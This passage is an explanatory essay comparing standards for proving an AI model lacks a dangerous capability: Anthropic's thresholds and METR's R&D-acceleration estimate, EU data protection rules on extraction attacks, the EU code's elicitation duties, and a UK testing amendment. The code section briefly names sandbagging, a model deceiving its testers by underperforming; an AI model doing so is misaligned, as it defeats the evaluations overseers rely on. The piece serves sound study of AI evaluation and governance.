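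The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents, makes this objection to the November release. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 from another exercise with teams of scientists. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still cited papers of little relevance and overrated small variations on existing work.

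Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have led to the opposite decision. This is a serious fault in a test. If the company had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold, readers could compare a score of 3 against it. Without such a number, the company can always describe a higher score next time as another modest improvement. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

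The teams also reported significant operational problems, some caused by the software around the model. A better-organised team might have got more out of the same weights.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz had made a related criticism of an earlier release. He thought Anthropic was right to release that model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for later models.

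### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.9

The sharpest disagreement is over AI research. AI systems cross Anthropic's threshold if they could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold because the company had not observed a sustained doubling of its own progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff. It reached the same conclusion for Opus 5.5.

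METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, provided outside evidence on both. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

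In November, METR published a broader study with much better access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz reports its central estimate as an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the threshold had not been crossed, a judgment Mowshowitz rejects outright.

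He has the stronger argument about proof of inability. The estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but the range extends to 3, so it does not prove that the true figure is below 2. Anthropic could reply that its threshold requires a *sustained* doubling and that its other reason, the gap between the model and senior researchers, still holds.

Readers can't settle the matter from the published evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations anyway. METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic had also changed the definitions of both this threshold and CB-2 since its previous risk report. Revising a definition can be an honest correction, but it makes inability claims harder to compare from year to year.

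### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law applies to personal data, not anonymous information, so a developer that can show its model is anonymous avoids many duties, such as answering requests to delete data from the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) what a developer must show.

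A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if nobody designed it to give out such data. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and also very unlikely that a user will obtain such data through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident. The authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

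A developer that publishes its model therefore has to allow for stronger attacks than one that restricts it to a few employees. The Board expects tests against several known kinds of attack, including attempts to reconstruct training data and to find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. It also expects records of how the developer chose and filtered its data and of any privacy techniques used in training. If the documents don't show that the measures worked, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

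The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no number. The threshold matters more as the number of people in the training data grows. If the data mentions 100 million people and an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting any given person's address, the expected number of exposed addresses is 100.

Later developments have made the identity of the attacker more important. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's highest court held that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the data protection law. Under that approach, the same information can be personal data for one company and not for another. A developer would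 still struggle to use this to defend a public chatbot that recites names and addresses, because the output itself identifies the person.

### The European standard for elicitation

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and Anthropic's system cards refer to a company framework written partly to meet it.

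Developers that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for serious risks. They must minimise under-elicitation and the chance that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. They must also match the elicitation effort that realistic misusers could manage, and test the model with tools and scaffolding equivalent to those in its expected use. Meta's first format for testing GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows would fail that last condition today, because it gave the model no room to reason and no debugger.

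The code leaves developers to decide who the realistic misusers are. A company that assumes lone amateurs can stop testing much earlier than one that assumes a criminal group with its own programmers, and both can claim to have followed the standard. What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time. The code partly allows for this by requiring developers to leave a safety margin, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, for factors such as under-elicitation and later improvements in a model's capabilities.

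The code imposes duties on developers but demands less explicit reasoning than Goemans and colleagues' template. Under the code, a developer can report its elicitation methods and scores without setting out every step from the scores to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. The template makes those steps explicit, but no law requires anyone to use it.

### Tests that would themselves be a crime

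UK law has ruled out elicitation as a way to test whether an image generator can produce indecent images of children. Making such an image is a crime whatever the tool, and the law contained no exception for safety testing, so anyone who succeeded in eliciting one would have committed the offence.

Developers could still examine the model's refusals or its training data, but both are poor substitutes. Even clean training data is not conclusive, because image generators can combine things they learned from separate pictures. The authorities could prove the capability only after an offender had used it, because nobody could lawfully look for it beforehand.

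In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under strict conditions. The amendment would not require developers to test their models. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed it but argued that testing should be compulsory.

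When approved testers find nothing, the result is strong evidence only if they tried as hard as an offender would. For a model with published weights, they would also have to try fine-tuning, since offenders can train a downloaded copy on illegal material. Testers may reasonably be unwilling to train on such material even with permission, and their results would then provide little evidence about what a copy trained on it could produce.

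### The same evidence under different standards

The standards differ on what somebody must show, who has to show it, and how strong an adversary they have to assume.

| Standard | What has to be shown | Who shows it | Assumed adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goemans and colleagues' template | The model doesn't raise a user to the next level of attacker | The developer, with independent review | A technical non-expert, in the worked example |
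| Anthropic's CB-2 threshold | The model can't replace rare, world-leading experts | Anthropic, with outside experts | A well-resourced team |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Extraction and accidental disclosure are both very unlikely | The developer, to a data protection authority | Anyone, with means they are reasonably likely to use |
| EU code of practice | The risk is acceptable after state-of-the-art elicitation | Developers that sign the code | Realistic misusers |
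| UK testing amendment | Nothing, since it only permits tests | Authorised testers | Not specified |

Copyright litigation can put the burden of proof on the plaintiffs rather than the developer. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs had to show that Llama could reproduce a meaningful amount of their books, and their failure to do so counted in Meta's favour. A data protection authority with equally weak evidence could rule against the developer.

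Suppose a developer's red team spends a month prompting a chatbot and never gets a woman's address. If she sued and had to prove that the chatbot could disclose it, the company might win on that evidence. Under Opinion 28/2024, the search bears on only one of the two conditions, because it doesn't test whether the address can be extracted from the weights. If the company has published the weights, the authority would also want to see the results of training the model on other people's addresses and then asking for hers.
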